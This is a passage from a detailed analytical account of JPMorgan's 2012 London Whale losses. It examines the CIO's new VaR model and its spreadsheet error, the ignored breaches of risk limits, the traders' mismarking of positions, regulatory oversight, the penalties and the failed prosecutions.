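If the index position still used $1 million of VaR per $1 billion under the new model, the last two figures would be $29 billion and $4 billion. The traders also dealt in several indices and tranches at once, and trades that partly offset each other use less VaR for the same notional, so the table doesn't give the amount that the CIO could buy. It does show that the traders would have had to sell a very large position under the old model but could add to it under the new one.

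Even the suggested limit of $70 million would have been looser than the original. If the new model gave half the VaR of the old one, a limit of $47.5 million would have been as strict as the original $95 million, and the CIO would still have been in breach by the same proportion. A $70 million limit under the new model was equivalent to $140 million under the old one. By keeping the limit at $95 million, JPMorgan in effect allowed the CIO $190 million of VaR under the old model, more than the temporary limit it had just set for the entire bank.

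One can reasonably argue against lowering the limit. A VaR limit is meant to show how many dollars the bank is willing to lose on a bad day. If the managers were willing to lose $95 million and then learned that their old model had overstated the likely loss, they could allow larger positions without taking more risk than they had wanted.

But this argument holds only if the new model was more accurate, which the Model Review Group had hardly tested, and if managers had chosen $95 million as a loss they would accept whatever the model. Managers more often set a limit by adding some room to the VaR a unit normally reports, and a limit set that way means little under a different model. It would have been safer to lower the limit in proportion when the model changed and then decide openly whether to raise it. Someone would then have had to explain why the CIO should be allowed to take twice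 as much risk, as measured by the old model.

JPMorgan also did not mention the change when it told investors about its first quarter that April. The bank published VaR in its 10-Q, so a reader comparing the CIO's VaR with earlier quarters could not tell that the bank had changed the measure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted this omission among the ways the bank misinformed the public.

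### Did the CIO change the model to make room for more risk?

JPMorgan says that the old model was too conservative, that work on its replacement began in 2011, and that the change was not meant to make room for more risk. The bank did not defend the conduct of its Chief Investment Office (CIO) in general. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase called the unit's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor". It also said in an SEC filing that regulators' January 2013 orders against it had much in common with its own recommendations. The bank and its critics therefore agreed that its controls had failed but disagreed about why staff had changed the model.

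The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was much harsher, finding that "risk evaluation models were manipulated to downplay risk". According to the subcommittee, the CIO pushed through the new VaR model to end the breach, then used the lower figures to take on more risk.

Neither the subcommittee nor the bank's task force had ideal evidence about what people were thinking. Several former employees in London declined to speak to the subcommittee, which could not compel them because they lived outside the United States. For some traders, it had to rely on parts of interview notes that the bank's representatives read aloud. The task force interviewed CIO staff and had help from outside lawyers, but the bank's management was reviewing its own failure. The emails are better evidence than either side's later explanations because staff wrote them before anyone knew how large the losses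 would be.

Work on the model began before the breach, as the bank says, so the CIO can't have commissioned it in response. But the order to cut RWA also dates from 2011, and by December the CIO was counting on model changes for more than half of its planned reduction, so it could still have wanted a lower number. Hagan and the traders may also have sincerely thought the old model's VaR was too high. The writer of the email about 9 January thought the new model explained the recent changes in VaR much better, and full revaluation was a reasonable method for a portfolio with tranches.

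The CIO's staff pressed the reviewers to approve the new model and looked forward to the end of their "limit issues". The desire for a more accurate model does not explain this hurry, because the CIO could have run both models side by side for a few months, kept its positions steady and switched when the tests were complete. In March, when the portfolio was in trouble, someone at the bank wrote in an email headed "priorities" that "we need to win on the methodology". The same writer warned that the CIO could not defend its positions if it had to reduce the portfolio.

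The CIO's staff probably believed that the new model was better, and were readier to believe it because they needed the lower risk figure. "Manipulated" is too strong a word for the January change if it means that someone knowingly built a false model. But the bank's claim that the motive was not to make room under the risk limit is hard to reconcile with the timing, or with the fact that a suggestion to lower the limit was not adopted.

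### Did JPMorgan need the OCC's approval?

In the summary of its report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations treated the OCC's approval as a requirement. But in the chapter on the VaR model, it wrote that a bank does not need the OCC's approval for VaR models used for internal risk management.

The second answer is probably right for the VaR in JPMorgan's quarterly filings (10-Qs), since it fits the capital rules. JPMorgan could therefore use Hagan's model for that VaR and for the CIO's limit once its own reviewers had approved the model.

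The bank would have needed the OCC's approval to use the model to calculate RWA as well. The December plan shows that the CIO hoped to reduce RWA through model changes, which may be why the report's summary confuses the two uses. The distinction offers limited reassurance, because the internal VaR restricted the traders from day to day.

JPMorgan itself set the $95 million limit, built the model and employed the people who reviewed it. The OCC could still have asked why the unit's VaR had halved while its positions were growing. It learned of the breach and the coming model change from the bank's routine reports but did not follow up at the time.

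## What did the other warnings show, and why did nobody act on them?

The new VaR model ended the breach of one limit. The CIO also had limits on its exposure to credit spreads, its estimated losses in a crisis and its actual losses, and its traders exceeded all of them in early 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches between January and April, including those of the VaR limit. That is about four per trading day, presumably because each day above a limit counted as a separate breach. The total therefore reflects how long the CIO stayed above its limits more than how often it crossed them.

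### The limits on credit spreads

A bank can measure its exposure to credit derivatives without estimating any probabilities, by calculating what a given change in spreads would cost. JPMorgan had two such measures. CS01 is the change in a portfolio's value if every spread rises by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). CSW10% is the change if every spread rises by a tenth of its current level, so that a spread of 6 percent becomes 6.6 percent.

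Suppose a bank has sold protection on $10 billion of an index of safe companies, with a spread of 1 percent. It has also bought protection on $2 billion of an index of risky companies, with a spread of 6 percent. As a rule of thumb for five-year contracts, when the spread moves by one basis point, the value of protection on $1 million changes by about $450.

| | Safe index, $10 billion sold | Risky index, $2 billion bought | Net result |
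|---|---|---|---|
| Every spread rises by one basis point (CS01) | −$4.5 million | +$0.9 million | −$3.6 million |
| Every spread rises by a tenth (CSW10%) | −$45 million | +$54 million | +$9 million |

CS01 shows this bank losing money when credit gets worse, while CSW10% shows it gaining. CSW10% is usually more realistic, because the spreads of risky companies tend to move further than those of safe ones. So the CIO's staff had reason to object that CS01 was a crude measure for a portfolio that combined safe and risky indices.

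However, both measures assume that all spreads move together. If only the safe index rises by ten basis points, the bank in the example loses $45 million and gains nothing on its hedge. JPMorgan's portfolio had a similar weakness. It lost $415 million on 10 April, and Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, emailed the bank's top executives that most of the loss came from IG9, an older index of North American companies with good credit ratings. She added that no other index had moved much.

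CS01 was still useful as a rough guide to size, since it grows with the position and nobody can lower it by choosing a different data window. According to the Senate subcommittee, the CIO's CS01 was about twice its limit in January and more than eleven times its limit by mid-April. Differences between safe and risky spreads could explain some excess, but they are unlikely to explain one that kept growing for three months. CIO staff discussed replacing the limit, and the traders kept adding positions.

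### Stress limits, stop-loss advisories and a limit that was missing

A stress limit caps the loss a bank expects in a particular bad event, such as a repeat of the 2008 market falls. The CIO breached its stress limits even though all credit spreads rise at once in most such scenarios, which can make a portfolio with large long and short positions look well protected.

Stop-loss advisories concern losses that have already happened. If a unit loses more than a set amount over a day or a longer period, its managers are supposed to discuss what to do, but the advisory doesn't force anyone to sell. It also depends on honest reporting, because a bank compares the advisory level with the losses its traders report, and the CIO's traders were understating their losses.

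The CIO had no limit on how large a share of one market it could hold (a concentration limit). An April email in the Senate subcommittee's exhibits gives the CIO's net position in IG9 as $82.2 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of trading in the whole market. Its net position in the European counterpart was $35 billion, or 8 to 12 days of trading. If the CIO had limited its sales to a tenth of each day's trading, selling its IG9 position would have taken 100 to 150 trading days, or five to seven months.

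A concentration limit would have been the simplest to check, because it needs only a list of positions and the market's trading volume. It would also have covered the cost of closing a position too large for its market, which VaR left out. The CIO's staff compared its positions with trading volume in April, after the traders had stopped buying.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

JPMorgan was also preparing to calculate the Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM), the Basel 2.5 estimate of the loss that a portfolio of tranches and their hedges should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. The bank's CRM for the SCP rose from $1.97 billion in early January to $6.3 billion seven weeks later.

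The new US rules were not yet in force, so the increase did not immediately raise JPMorgan's capital requirement. But taken at face value, an extra $4.3 billion of required capital is equivalent to about $54 billion of RWA, four times the reduction the CIO had planned in December.

The CIO received no CRM results for five of the seven weeks. It had daily VaR figures throughout, and from the end of January these came from the new model. When CRM results resumed, Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, thought they looked like "garbage".

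His first reaction was understandable, because the measure was new and hard to calculate, and an estimate that triples in a few weeks often reflects a data error. He was right to have the figures checked. The bank's modellers, who worked outside the CIO, found that the CIO's position had grown by $33 billion, which was enough to explain the increase.

This answer should have changed the discussion. Until then the CIO could suspect an error in the model, but now it knew that the estimate had risen because its own traders had bought more, and it could confirm the $33 billion from its own records. Even a risk manager who thought $6.3 billion was the wrong figure had no good reason to doubt that the risk had increased, yet the CIO did not reduce the portfolio.

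The CRM model put the chance of losing $6.3 billion or more within a year at one in 1,000. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, which suggests that the model underestimated the risk, even though the two figures are close. If a forecaster put the chance of 100 millimetres of rain at one in 1,000 and 99 millimetres fell the next day, people would suspect that the forecaster had underestimated the chance of heavy rain.

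The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the CIO's actual loss mostly by coincidence. The loss came in a year without a financial crisis, and much of it was caused by the size of the CIO's own positions, which a model based on past prices would largely miss. The portfolio also kept growing after the modellers calculated the estimate, so the estimate and the loss were for different portfolios. The CRM was valuable in February because it rose steeply as the traders added risk.

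### Sorting positions to lower the capital requirement

The CIO's staff also looked for a way to lower the capital requirement without selling. Under Basel 2.5, the CRM covers only tranches and their hedges, while other credit index positions go into a separate calculation based on VaR, stressed VaR and the incremental risk charge. The staff tried to divide the CIO's tranches and indices between the two calculations to get the lowest total requirement.

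An invented case shows how this works. A bank has three positions:

- it has sold protection on tranches, and would lose $600 million on them in a severe year
- it has bought protection on an index, and would gain $400 million on it in the same year
- it has sold protection on a similar index, and would lose $400 million on it

Together the three would lose $600 million. Suppose that under the second calculation the bank must hold $150 million of capital against the index protection it has sold if that position is counted alone, but none if the protection it has bought offsets it.

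| Where the bank puts the protection it has bought | Capital for tranches (CRM) | Capital for other indices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the index protection it has sold | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| With the tranches | $200 million | $150 million | $350 million |

The bank saves $250 million by moving one position from one list to the other, and its risk doesn't change. If the bank bought the protection to hedge its tranches, the rules allow it to count the two together, and the lower figure is correct. But deciding which positions are hedges often involves judgement.

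But the CIO's staff were choosing the classification to get the total they wanted. Whether a position is a hedge depends on how its value moves with another position, not on which grouping requires less capital. A bank that regroups its positions whenever doing so would lower its capital requirement will usually report less risk than it has, even if both models are accurate, so validating the models would not reveal the problem.

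This episode is clearer evidence of motive than the change of VaR model in January. The CIO could argue that its new VaR model measured risk better, but that argument is hard to make for a grouping of positions chosen because it required the least capital.

### Why the portfolio kept growing

The SCP's notional tripled to $157 billion in the first quarter. If the growth ended when Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, the traders added almost $2 billion per trading day.

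One of the earliest warnings came from Bruno Iksil, the trader the press later called the London Whale. In emails at the end of January, published by the Senate subcommittee, he wrote that the notional amounts were becoming "scary" and that the potential for gains was limited. He saw no option but to leave the positions alone and "let the book simply die". He also noticed that trying to contain losses was making the portfolio bigger. A member of staff admitted in another January email that "the book doesn't behave as intended".

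Iksil's point about containing losses explains much of what followed. Selling more protection earned the CIO more fees. Because the CIO was such a large participant, its selling also pushed the spread down, which raised the value of the protection it had already sold. The traders could therefore slow their reported losses for a while by selling more. But this exposed them to a larger loss when they stopped, because the market would lose its biggest seller and other participants would know that the CIO eventually had to buy protection back.

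By the third week of March the CIO's managers were alarmed. One email about the increase in credit positions contains the remark "Ina is freaking--really! Call me". The traders were still selling protection on 22 March, and Drew ordered them to stop the next day.

A rise in RWA seems to have mattered more in the decision to halt trading than the breaches of risk limits. According to an email about the halt, which begins with the "new RWA increase," Drew wanted no trades until everyone had discussed a plan for reduction. By then the CIO had been over its CS01 limit since January and had known about the $6.3 billion CRM for weeks. The halt was right, but it left the bank with a portfolio three times as large as in January and no easy way to sell it.

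That same day Iksil wrote to a colleague that "you don't lose 500M without consequences". The CIO's official loss for the year was only $277 million.

### How the traders hid part of the losses

Because credit derivatives do not trade on an exchange with a single closing price, a trader has to choose a value for each position, called a mark, at the end of each day. Dealers quote a price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell, and the CIO had normally used the midpoint. During the first quarter, its traders began using marks more favourable to the CIO, at first slightly and later close to the edge of the quoted range.

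The portfolio was so large that small changes in marks had large effects. By the rule of thumb above, moving the mark on the $82.2 billion IG9 position by one basis point changes the CIO's reported result by about $37 million. The trader would not have to invent a price to do this, since a slightly lower spread may well be within the range dealers are quoting.

In one of his January emails, Iksil wrote that the CIO could show it was "not at mids but on realistic level". The midpoint can be a poor estimate, especially when few people are trading and the quotes are far apart, so accounting rules let a bank choose the price within the range that best represents fair value. But the CIO had far more to sell than dealers would take at their quoted prices, so its realistic price was worse than the midpoint. If its traders had departed from the midpoint honestly, they would have reported larger losses.

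Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the marks, kept a spreadsheet in mid-March comparing them with midpoints. According to the Senate subcommittee, the CIO had reported a loss of $161 million for the year by 16 March, but the loss would have been $593 million at midpoints. Iksil told Grout by phone that day, "I can't keep this going". He said it was "getting idiotic" and that he didn't know where "he", probably their supervisor Javier Martin-Artajo, wanted to stop. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, an account of the Senate's findings, says managers pressured the traders to understate losses and puts the total understatement at about $660 million, the amount by which the bank later restated its results.

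The traders disclosed some of the problem in the profit report for 20 March, when the official loss for the year was $275 million. A comment in the report described a "lag" of $600 million to $800 million as material, and Iksil told Martin-Artajo in a call that he had written it. The word "lag" suggested that prices were temporarily behind where they should be and would catch up, so a manager could read the comment without concluding that the CIO had already lost the money. Still, anyone who read it had reason to ask what this further gap of up to $800 million was.

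The false marks weakened several other checks. Because the reported losses were smaller, stop-loss advisories came later than they should have, and a backtest of the new VaR model could have missed exceptions. The new model gave the CIO a lower estimate of its future losses, and the traders gave it lower figures for its past losses, so the two seemed to support each other.

### What happened in April and May

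*The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg reported on the CIO's positions on 6 April. On 10 April, the next full trading day in London and New York, the CIO first put its loss for the day at $5.7 million, then at $394.7 million. The final figure was $415 million, which brought the loss for the year so far to $1.2 billion.

In her email about this loss, Drew called it an "8 standard deviation event". If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss that large would happen about once in six trillion years. More likely, the CIO's estimate of a standard deviation was wrong for this portfolio. Bank officials also told the Senate subcommittee that the press reports had led them to expect large losses, and Grout said he had expected a "bloodbath". Three days after the loss, Jamie Dimon dismissed the concerns as a "tempest in a teapot" on an earnings call.

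On 17 April Drew asked Martin-Artajo to start getting some of the mark back, and mentioned "an extra basis point you can tweak". She later explained that the traders had told her their marks were conservative, and that she wanted them to show a recovery if there was one. That may be true, and if she believed the marks were too low, asking for a correction was not dishonest. But the marks were already too favourable, and a manager who doesn't know that should ask for an independent valuation before suggesting which way to move them. The CIO reported a gain of $10 million that day, after eight days of losses, and the subcommittee knew of no analysis of the marks behind that gain.

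JPMorgan's trading partners were harder to persuade that the CIO's valuations were right. The two sides of a derivative contract usually post cash with each other as its value changes, so that each is protected if the other fails. If the CIO valued a contract too highly, it expected more cash than the other bank thought it owed. These disputes began in March and reached $690 million in mid-April. Drew told the subcommittee that the CIO had never had disputes above $200 million before 2012.

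By 20 April ten banks were disputing the CIO's values. Morgan Stanley, which had the largest dispute, had traded the same kind of tranche with JPMorgan's own dealers and found that their values agreed closely with its own, while the CIO's did not. JPMorgan could have checked this internally. It had two prices for similar contracts, and the CIO, which had the losses, was using the more favorable ones.

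These disputes with other banks were the most effective check on the CIO. The other banks had their own valuations and would lose money if they accepted the CIO's, so they had no reason to drop the disputes. John Hogan, JPMorgan's chief risk officer, wrote on 20 April that the disputes were not "a good sign" and that he would investigate. A week later the bank sent his deputy, Ashley Bacon, to London. In May Bacon made the CIO use midpoints and the same independent pricing service as the investment bank. Total disputes fell from $520 million on 20 April to $25 million by 25 May.

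### Why the bank's own checks failed

The CIO's risk managers were supposed to challenge its traders, but they didn't feel independent of the unit's managers. In practice they answered to Drew, and the CIO had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012. Under JPMorgan's rules, a unit's managers were among those who could excuse its breaches. A risk manager who insisted on cutting the positions would have had to oppose his superiors when selling meant realising a large loss.

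Each warning also had a plausible objection. CS01 treated safe and risky spreads alike, the CRM was new, the old VaR was supposedly too conservative, and most of the marks fell within dealers' quotes. Douglas Braunstein, then the chief financial officer, described the collateral disputes to the Senate subcommittee as "noise in the markets that could be problematic". Most of these objections were partly right, which made them easy to accept one at a time. But the portfolio could be safe only if all of the measures were overstating the danger while it tripled in size.

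A separate team, the CIO's Valuation Control Group, checked the traders' marks at the end of each month. JPMorgan's internal auditors criticised this team on 30 March, the last trading day of the quarter. They found that it used models the Model Review Group had never examined, had not properly documented how far a mark could differ from the midpoint, and had given too little thought to reserves for very large positions. The team nevertheless accepted the CIO's marks for the end of March.

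JPMorgan's controller then led a special review of the marks from January to April, with valuation experts from the investment bank. In a memorandum of 10 May, the reviewers reported that the CIO had used "advantageous" prices, exceeded some of the permitted differences and become more aggressive during the quarter. They calculated that it had reported $512 million less in losses than it would have using midpoint prices. They still accepted the marks as "consistent with industry practices" because most were within the range dealers had quoted.

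The reviewers had the evidence they needed but applied the wrong test. They checked whether each price was permissible and missed that the choice of prices was biased. A mark inside the quoted range can be an honest estimate, but an honest trader's marks should sometimes be favourable and sometimes unfavourable. If each of 20 positions had an equal and independent chance of an error in either direction, all 20 errors would be favourable about once in a million times. Real marks are related to one another, so the odds are less extreme, but a total of $512 million in one direction needed an explanation.

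A spokeswoman for the bank admitted "significant mistakes" in response to the Senate's findings but said senior management "acted in good faith and never had any intent to mislead anyone", according to International Business Times' *Senate Investigation Says JPMorgan Chase Ignored Growing Trading Risks and Hid Losses*. Drew and others told the subcommittee that the bank did not know about the deliberate mismarking in March and April. Hogan's email and Bacon's trip to London support this for at least some senior managers. Good faith is a weaker defence for failing to act on limit breaches, because a manager can act on a breach without suspecting anyone of lying.

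### Why the OCC did not step in

The OCC received reports of the CIO's other breaches and asked no more about them at the time than it had about the VaR breach. Some of the regular data on the CIO's results also stopped arriving in early 2012, and the OCC did not press the bank for the missing data until after newspapers reported on the trades.

According to Mother Jones, OCC officials told the Senate hearing in March 2013 that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. This was a reasonable way to plan their work at the start of the year, because a supervisor can't closely examine every unit of a bank like JPMorgan. Most of the CIO's investments were safe, and JPMorgan's investment bank traded derivatives on a far larger scale.

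The OCC's view that the CIO was low-risk is a much weaker explanation for ignoring the breach reports. Supervisors collect such reports to find out when a low-risk part of a bank has become dangerous. By deciding in advance that the CIO was low-risk, the OCC gave itself a reason to pay little attention to evidence that this had changed. The missing data should also have alerted the OCC. A bank may have an innocent reason for not sending a report, but a supervisor has to notice that the report is missing before it can ask why.

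The OCC also depended on JPMorgan for nearly everything it knew about the portfolio. The CIO's model produced the VaR figures, and the CIO's traders reported the losses. Morgan Stanley and the other trading partners had their own valuations of the trades, but an OCC examiner recorded the $690 million peak in their disputes with JPMorgan in minutes dated 14 May, four days after the bank publicly announced its loss. In an internal email that month, an OCC official called the CIO's hedge "make believe voodoo magic".

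## What was wrong with the new model, and how much of the loss can be blamed on it?

JPMorgan stopped using Hagan's value-at-risk (VaR) model on 10 May 2012, the day it announced its loss, and went back to the old one. The most detailed account of the model's defects is an appendix to the Management Task Force's report on the losses, which JPMorgan published in January 2013.

### A model run by hand

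Hagan's model was a chain of Excel spreadsheets. Someone had to complete them by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another, according to the task force's report as quoted by Dolfing (2024), a consultant who writes about failed projects. A person who pastes a column in the wrong place, or pastes yesterday's prices again, usually gets no error message, and the last spreadsheet still produces a VaR figure that may look normal.

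Hagan, who knew the spreadsheets best, ran the model after building it. People tend to overlook steps they take for granted in their own work, and a second person working from written instructions would have had to ask about them. The task force found that staff often changed the formulas and code with too few controls, so a few weeks after the Model Review Group approved the model in January, the CIO might have been using a different version.

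The bank later discovered that the model relied on a pricing component that the group had never approved. It also found that some tranches traded so rarely that their recorded prices stayed the same for days, which made them look less volatile than they were. The CIO had agreed to automate the process when the group approved the model, but never did.

### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

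The famous error was in a single formula. To reprice a credit derivative for a past day's market move, the model had to measure how much the hazard rate had changed that day. A hazard rate is the yearly probability that a company will default, given that it has not defaulted so far, and analysts infer it from market spreads. For tranches, the model also needed estimates of correlation, which describes how much different companies' defaults tend to coincide. The task force's report, as quoted in Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020), places the error in the calculation of relative changes in hazard rates and correlation estimates.

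Hagan meant to divide each change in a hazard rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, also describes this error. If a hazard rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the intended formula would give a change of about 9.5 percent, while the spreadsheet would give about 4.8 percent.

| | Calculation | Relative change |
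|---|---|---|
| Intended formula | 0.2 ÷ 2.1 | 9.5% |
| Formula in the spreadsheet | 0.2 ÷ 4.2 | 4.8% |

Most people would divide the change by the old rate and get 10 percent. Dividing by the average of the old and new rates is also reasonable, because a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent and a fall back to 2.0 percent then count as changes of the same size. But the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates, which is always twice their average, so it halved every change it was applied to.

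If a portfolio's gains and losses are proportional to changes in hazard rates, halving every change also halves VaR, because the worst 33 days stay the same and the loss on each is halved. The gains and losses on the portfolio's tranches were not proportional. Suppose a bank that has sold protection on a high tranche loses $2 million if hazard rates rise by 5 percent and $6 million if they rise by 10 percent. The faulty formula would treat a 10 percent rise as a 5 percent rise, so the model would show a loss of $2 million, a third of the correct figure. For a low tranche, where each further rise in rates adds less to the loss, the model would show more than half the correct figure.

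The task force did not know when the error had entered the spreadsheet, whether it affected every instrument, or how much it lowered VaR. Whether it affected every instrument matters a great deal for a portfolio of large positions that partly offset each other. Suppose a correct model would show a bank losing $100 million on its tranches on a bad day and gaining $80 million on an index that hedges them, for a net loss of $20 million. If the error halves both figures, the model shows a loss of $10 million. If it halves only the tranche loss, the model shows a gain of $30 million, and the day is no longer counted among the bank's bad days.

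A reviewer could have found the error in a few minutes by entering a single rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent and checking the result with a calculator. The bank decided to stop using the model before anyone noticed this error, so it already had enough other reasons to do so. In the passage that Dear Analyst quotes, the task force wrote that "further errors were discovered" after that decision, and called this one the most significant.

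### How much of the fall in VaR came from the error?

The new model was expected to change the CIO's VaR even if it worked perfectly, because it repriced every contract in full. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Hagan expected VaR to be about 20 percent lower. Senior managers heard in January that it would be 44 percent lower. VaR fell by 50 percent when the CIO switched models.

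The CIO's VaR under the old model was $132 million at the time, and its limit was $95 million. The table shows what the VaR would have been after each of these reductions.

| Reduction in VaR | CIO VaR | Position against the $95 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as Hagan expected | $106 million | $11 million over |
| 44%, as managers were told | $74 million | $21 million under |
| 50%, the actual fall | $66 million | $29 million under |

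If Hagan was right that a sound version of his model would lower VaR by 20 percent, it would not have ended the breach. That reduction brings VaR below the $95 million limit only if the old model's figure is below about $119 million, and the CIO's VaR under the old model had passed that level by the end of January.

The effects of the method and the error would multiply, so the fall cannot be split into 20 percentage points for the method and 30 for the error. If the method cut VaR by 20 percent, as Hagan expected, and the error then halved it, the total fall would be 60 percent, to $53 million. The actual fall was 50 percent, so either the method lowered VaR by less than Hagan expected or the error did not affect the whole portfolio. Other defects in the model could also have raised or lowered the figure.

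By April the gap between the models was wider. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million and the old one $192 million. If the formula error exactly halved the new figure, correcting it would give $136 million, still 29 percent below the old model's figure. The same correction in January gives $132 million, which is no lower than the old model's figure. This rough arithmetic suggests that the error explains most of the gap in January, and that the intended method, or defects nobody has measured, explains a good part of it in April. It also suggests that the CIO would have been well over its limit on both dates with the correct formula.

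Forensic Legibility describes a dispute over whether the formula was deliberate manipulation or an error that happened to help the CIO. A mistake seems more likely, because confusing a sum with an average is an ordinary slip, and someone falsifying VaR would have had little reason to choose a method that any reviewer could expose with a calculator. But the CIO's wish for a lower number can still explain why the mistake survived. When the Comprehensive Risk Measure came out alarmingly high in February, the CIO's head of market risk suspected an error and had it checked. Yet the CIO had begun using the new VaR even though it was below the old one by more than twice as much as the model's author expected.

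### What JPMorgan told investors

In a filing of 13 April 2012, JPMorgan reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. Four weeks later it revised the figure to $129 million, calculated with the old model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* points out that the April filing did not disclose the change of model. Readers of that filing could not have known that the CIO's risk was almost twice as high by the measure JPMorgan had used until January.

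After the $415 million loss on 10 April, JPMorgan's communications officer also told reporters that the trades were hedges and that regulators were fully aware of them. The Senate subcommittee concluded that neither claim was true, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Misled Investors, Dodged Regulators, Senate Report Says*.

On 10 May Jamie Dimon told analysts that the bank had introduced a new VaR model in the first quarter, now considered it inadequate and had gone back to the old one. An analyst asked why the bank had changed models. Dimon replied that it was constantly updating its models to improve them. As the Senate subcommittee noted, he did not mention that the CIO had been over its limit when it made the change.

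US securities rules require a company to explain significant changes to the models behind the market risk figures in its quarterly and annual reports. The SEC asked JPMorgan why it had not disclosed its new model earlier. Douglas Braunstein, who was still chief financial officer, replied in a December 2012 letter, according to a news report reposted by Better Markets, *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* (2013). He argued that there was "no model change" under the law because the bank had made only an "interim change" and had reversed it by the time it filed its quarterly report in May.

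Braunstein may have been right about the quarterly report, since all the VaR figures in it came from the old model. His answer is a much weaker defence of the April filing, which included a figure from the new model. The bank's senior managers could not claim to be unaware of the change's effect, because staff had told them in January to expect it to lower VaR sharply.

Still, the missing disclosure cannot have caused the trades, because Ina Drew had stopped the traders on 23 March, three weeks before the April filing. If the filing had included an honest figure, shareholders would have had a warning about a month earlier, when the bank already held the positions but much of the loss was still to come.

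In April 2013, JPMorgan announced another method for measuring the portfolio's VaR, at least its fourth since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). This time the bank disclosed the change with its quarterly results and said it wanted to measure the portfolio the same way as similar products in its investment bank.

### The restatement and the penalties

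JPMorgan corrected its reported profit separately from its VaR. On 13 July 2012 it announced that the Synthetic Credit Portfolio had lost $5.8 billion in the first six months of the year, and it restated its first-quarter results, lowering revenue by $660 million and profit after tax by $459 million. It had to restate them because the traders had put false values on their positions, and it would have had to do so even with a perfect VaR model.

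According to the SEC, reviews in April and early May had already alerted senior managers to serious weaknesses in how the CIO's Valuation Control Group checked the traders' marks. The managers recommended delaying the quarterly report, but they did not adequately inform the Audit Committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the bank's accounts, about the weaknesses.

Regulators in the United States and Britain fined the bank in September and October 2013.

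| Regulator | Penalty | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million | poor oversight, governance and risk management |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million | poor oversight and risk management by the parent company |
| SEC | $200 million | misstated results and weak accounting controls |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain | £137.6 million, about $220 million | failings in controls and in its dealings with the regulator |
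| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), US | $100 million | reckless trading in a credit index |

News reports often give the bank's total penalties as $920 million, which leaves out the CFTC's later penalty. Dolfing includes it and arrives at $1.02 billion, about a sixth of what the bank lost on the trades. The British penalty would have been £196.6 million without the 30 percent discount the bank received for settling early, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013).

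The CFTC's case concerned 29 February 2012, when the traders sold more than $7 billion of protection on one index, most of it within a few hours. In its order, a copy of which circulates as *JPMorgan admits fault in trading loss*, the CFTC found that they had acted recklessly. By the CIO's rule of thumb, $7 billion of index protection used about $7 million of VaR under the old model, so that day's selling would have taken up more than 7 percent of the unit's limit. The CIO had been over that limit for weeks under the old model.

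JPMorgan also penalised its own executives. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million, and that the bank replaced the managers responsible for the losses and took back as much of their past pay as it could. Dimon's salary stayed at $1.5 million, so the whole cut came from his bonus. The directors said they had weighed the CIO's losses against a year of record profits.

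### The cases against individuals

In August 2013 US prosecutors charged Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout with hiding losses. They did not charge Bruno Iksil, who had agreed to testify against the two men. Neither defendant came to trial. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in 2015, and Grout lived in France, which does not extradite its own citizens.

In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges. They no longer believed they could rely on Iksil's testimony, because of things he had recently said and written about the case. The SEC dropped its civil suit against the two men the following month.

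The FCA ended its investigation of Iksil in 2015 without taking action. In 2016 it fined Achilles Macris, who ran the CIO's London office, £792,900 for not being open with the regulator about the portfolio's problems. No court convicted anyone over the London Whale trades.

None of the criminal charges concerned the VaR model. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that someone meant to deceive, which is easier when a trader has recorded one price and privately admitted that another is more realistic. With the model, they would have had to show that Hagan or his superiors knew the result was wrong, but there is good evidence that they thought the old VaR was too high.

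### Would the old model have stopped the trades?

The new model can be blamed only for what the CIO did while relying on it. The CIO used it from the end of January, and the traders stopped adding positions on 23 March, so the model could have contributed to the buying for about eight weeks. Positions the traders had already built also lost money, and nobody has published a reliable split of the loss between older and newer trades.

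Under the new model, the CIO's VaR barely changed during those weeks, from $66 million when the bank adopted the model to $68 million on 6 April. Under the old model, it rose from $132 million to $192 million over the same period. A manager who looked only at the new VaR would have seen a stable unit well below its limit while the traders built one of the largest positions in the history of their market.

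But JPMorgan might have let them do so under the old model too. When the breach occurred in January, the bank raised its overall VaR limit instead of making the CIO sell. The CIO also exceeded its other limits for months, and its managers did not enforce them. The Yale School of Management's case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* says that the bank implemented the new VaR model badly, but that the traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures in the same quarter.

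The January decision is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the bank raised the limit only briefly, when the CIO expected a new model to solve the problem within days. Without the new model in prospect, the CIO would have had to ask for a much larger and longer increase. By April its VaR under the old model was $192 million, while the temporary limit for the whole bank had been $140 million. Dimon would probably have had to approve each increase himself, whereas the CIO's managers could handle most other breaches within their own unit.

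So the old model would probably have caused an argument among the bank's top managers in February. They might well have stopped the traders several weeks earlier than Drew did, though the model would not have forced them to. The CIO would surely have told Dimon and his risk officers that the old VaR was too high, and much would have depended on whether they believed it.

### Could a correct VaR have shown a loss of this size?

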